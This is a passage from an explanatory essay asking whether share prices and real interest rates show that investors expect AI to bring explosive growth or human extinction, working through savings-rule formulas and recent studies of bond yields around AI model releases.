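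A simple example supports him. Suppose an investor sees a 60 percent chance that share prices double, a 30 percent chance that they stay the same, and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If the investor shorts $100 of shares and prices double, they lose $100. Even if prices halved before the extinction, early enough for the investor to enjoy the $50 gain, the average result would be a loss of $55. Shorting the market would therefore be a bad bet, even though a 10 percent chance of extinction is a good reason to want safer AI.

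Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect wars or cyberattacks to cause a crash that humanity survives. They could buy insurance against a crash, but might have to pay for it for many years. Timing matters even to investors who are right in the long run. Cowen himself mentions that Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

A stock market crash wouldn't prove that people who worry about AI risk are right, either. Kotlikoff (2026) reports in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that the Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, fell by 8 percent between 6 October and the start of November. He feared that overpriced AI shares would bring down the market. If shares fall because AI disappoints investors, extinction from AI becomes less likely.

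### The interest-rate test

Bonds provide a better test than shares. In the remark about bonds that Cowen linked to that September, the writer asked why anyone would lend at 5 percent in an all-or-nothing future. Three economists had developed this idea in a January 2023 essay, and Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) introduced them as some of Cowen's favourite thinkers.

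Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard rule about saving. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, *h* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People have little or no reason to save if they expect to become much richer soon or to die, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade them to lend.

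With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the rule gives these rates:

| What people expect | ρ | *h* | γ*g* | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 2% | 13% |

The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 and around 2.5 percent in 2025. The 5 percent in the remark Cowen linked to is not adjusted for inflation, so the real rate in September 2026 was probably similar. In the British, American, Australian and Canadian data that Chow and colleagues used, real rates had never gone above 5 percent.

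In the same data, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. Nobody has good data on how they respond to the risk of extinction, but people do save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

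### What bond prices can't distinguish

Most people aren't certain about AI. Let *P* be the chance that, by the time a loan of *T* years ends, the lender is either dead or so rich that repayment hardly matters. Then, roughly,

rise in the yearly interest rate = −ln(1 − *P*) ÷ *T*

A 50 percent chance of dying within 30 years adds about 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate, and the same chance of becoming rich adds about as much. In the fuller model that Chow and colleagues use, raising the chance that advanced AI is misaligned from zero to 100 percent only raises the 30-year rate from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. High rates would therefore show that investors expected something dramatic, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

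The timing matters much more. Someone who in 2022 thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by 2032, and the same yearly chance after that, should have expected interest rates to be 6.5 percentage points higher. Investors clearly didn't share that view. Chow and colleagues conclude that either AI is further away or there is a lot of money to be made by betting that rates will rise. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, has said that he made this bet against 30-year government bonds. If rates rose by 3 percentage points, a fund holding bonds that repay after about 20 years on average would lose up to 60 percent of its value.

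The bet, though, pays out when money is about to lose its value. Investors can be very good at discovering secrets when they can profit from them. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent, and the economist Armen Alchian used the rise to work out that the bombs contained lithium. But as a commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* points out, nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent.

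Borrowing avoids part of this problem. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay $5 on average. They can spend the money now, for instance on AI safety, and don't need other investors to come to agree with them. But one person can't borrow enough to move the world's interest rates, so rates would still be slow to reflect what a worried minority believes.

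### When AI might lower interest rates

Faster growth doesn't always raise interest rates. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker argues that AI might create much better things to buy, so people would want to save for them and rates could fall. This weakens the link between rates and a boom, but not the link between rates and extinction, because people who expected extinction would have no future purchases to save for.

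Uncertainty also makes people save. If they might end up either much richer or much poorer, they will want some safe savings. Leaving extinction aside, a common version of the rule is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* − ½γ² × variance of growth

If γ is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 5 percent and its standard deviation from 2 to 20 percentage points, the real rate falls from 4.9 to 3 percent. That is an extreme amount of uncertainty, but AI might justify it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero.

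Share prices are even harder to interpret. AI may raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Under the simple rule without uncertainty, with γ at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, raising growth from 2 to 5 percent cuts the price of a share from about 33 times its yearly dividend to 17 times.

In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi report that yields on long-term American government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. At first they thought investors had become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Marginal Revolution shared the paper and answered "No" to the question in its title, whether markets believe in transformative AI.

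By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had extended their study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), to 30 AI model releases. They find that the falls in bond yields were concentrated around releases that forecasters treated as good news about the speed of AI progress, and they now suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. Bond investors do seem to respond to AI, but economists can't yet tell what those investors expect.

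### A 10 percent risk

In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60 percent of economists said AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If the economists polled accept the rule about saving, most of them expect neither explosive growth nor extinction any time soon.

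The Clark Center polled economists again in September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, but it presented the question as one about the AI investment boom, including overpriced shares and the economy's dependence on a few companies. The poll therefore doesn't show how likely economists think extinction is.

If every investor put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, the formula implies that the ten-year real rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more likely causes than AI. Bond prices are good evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform or destroy the world within a few years. But ordinary movements in interest rates could easily hide the effect of a 10 percent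 risk of extinction, which would justify an enormous effort to prevent it.
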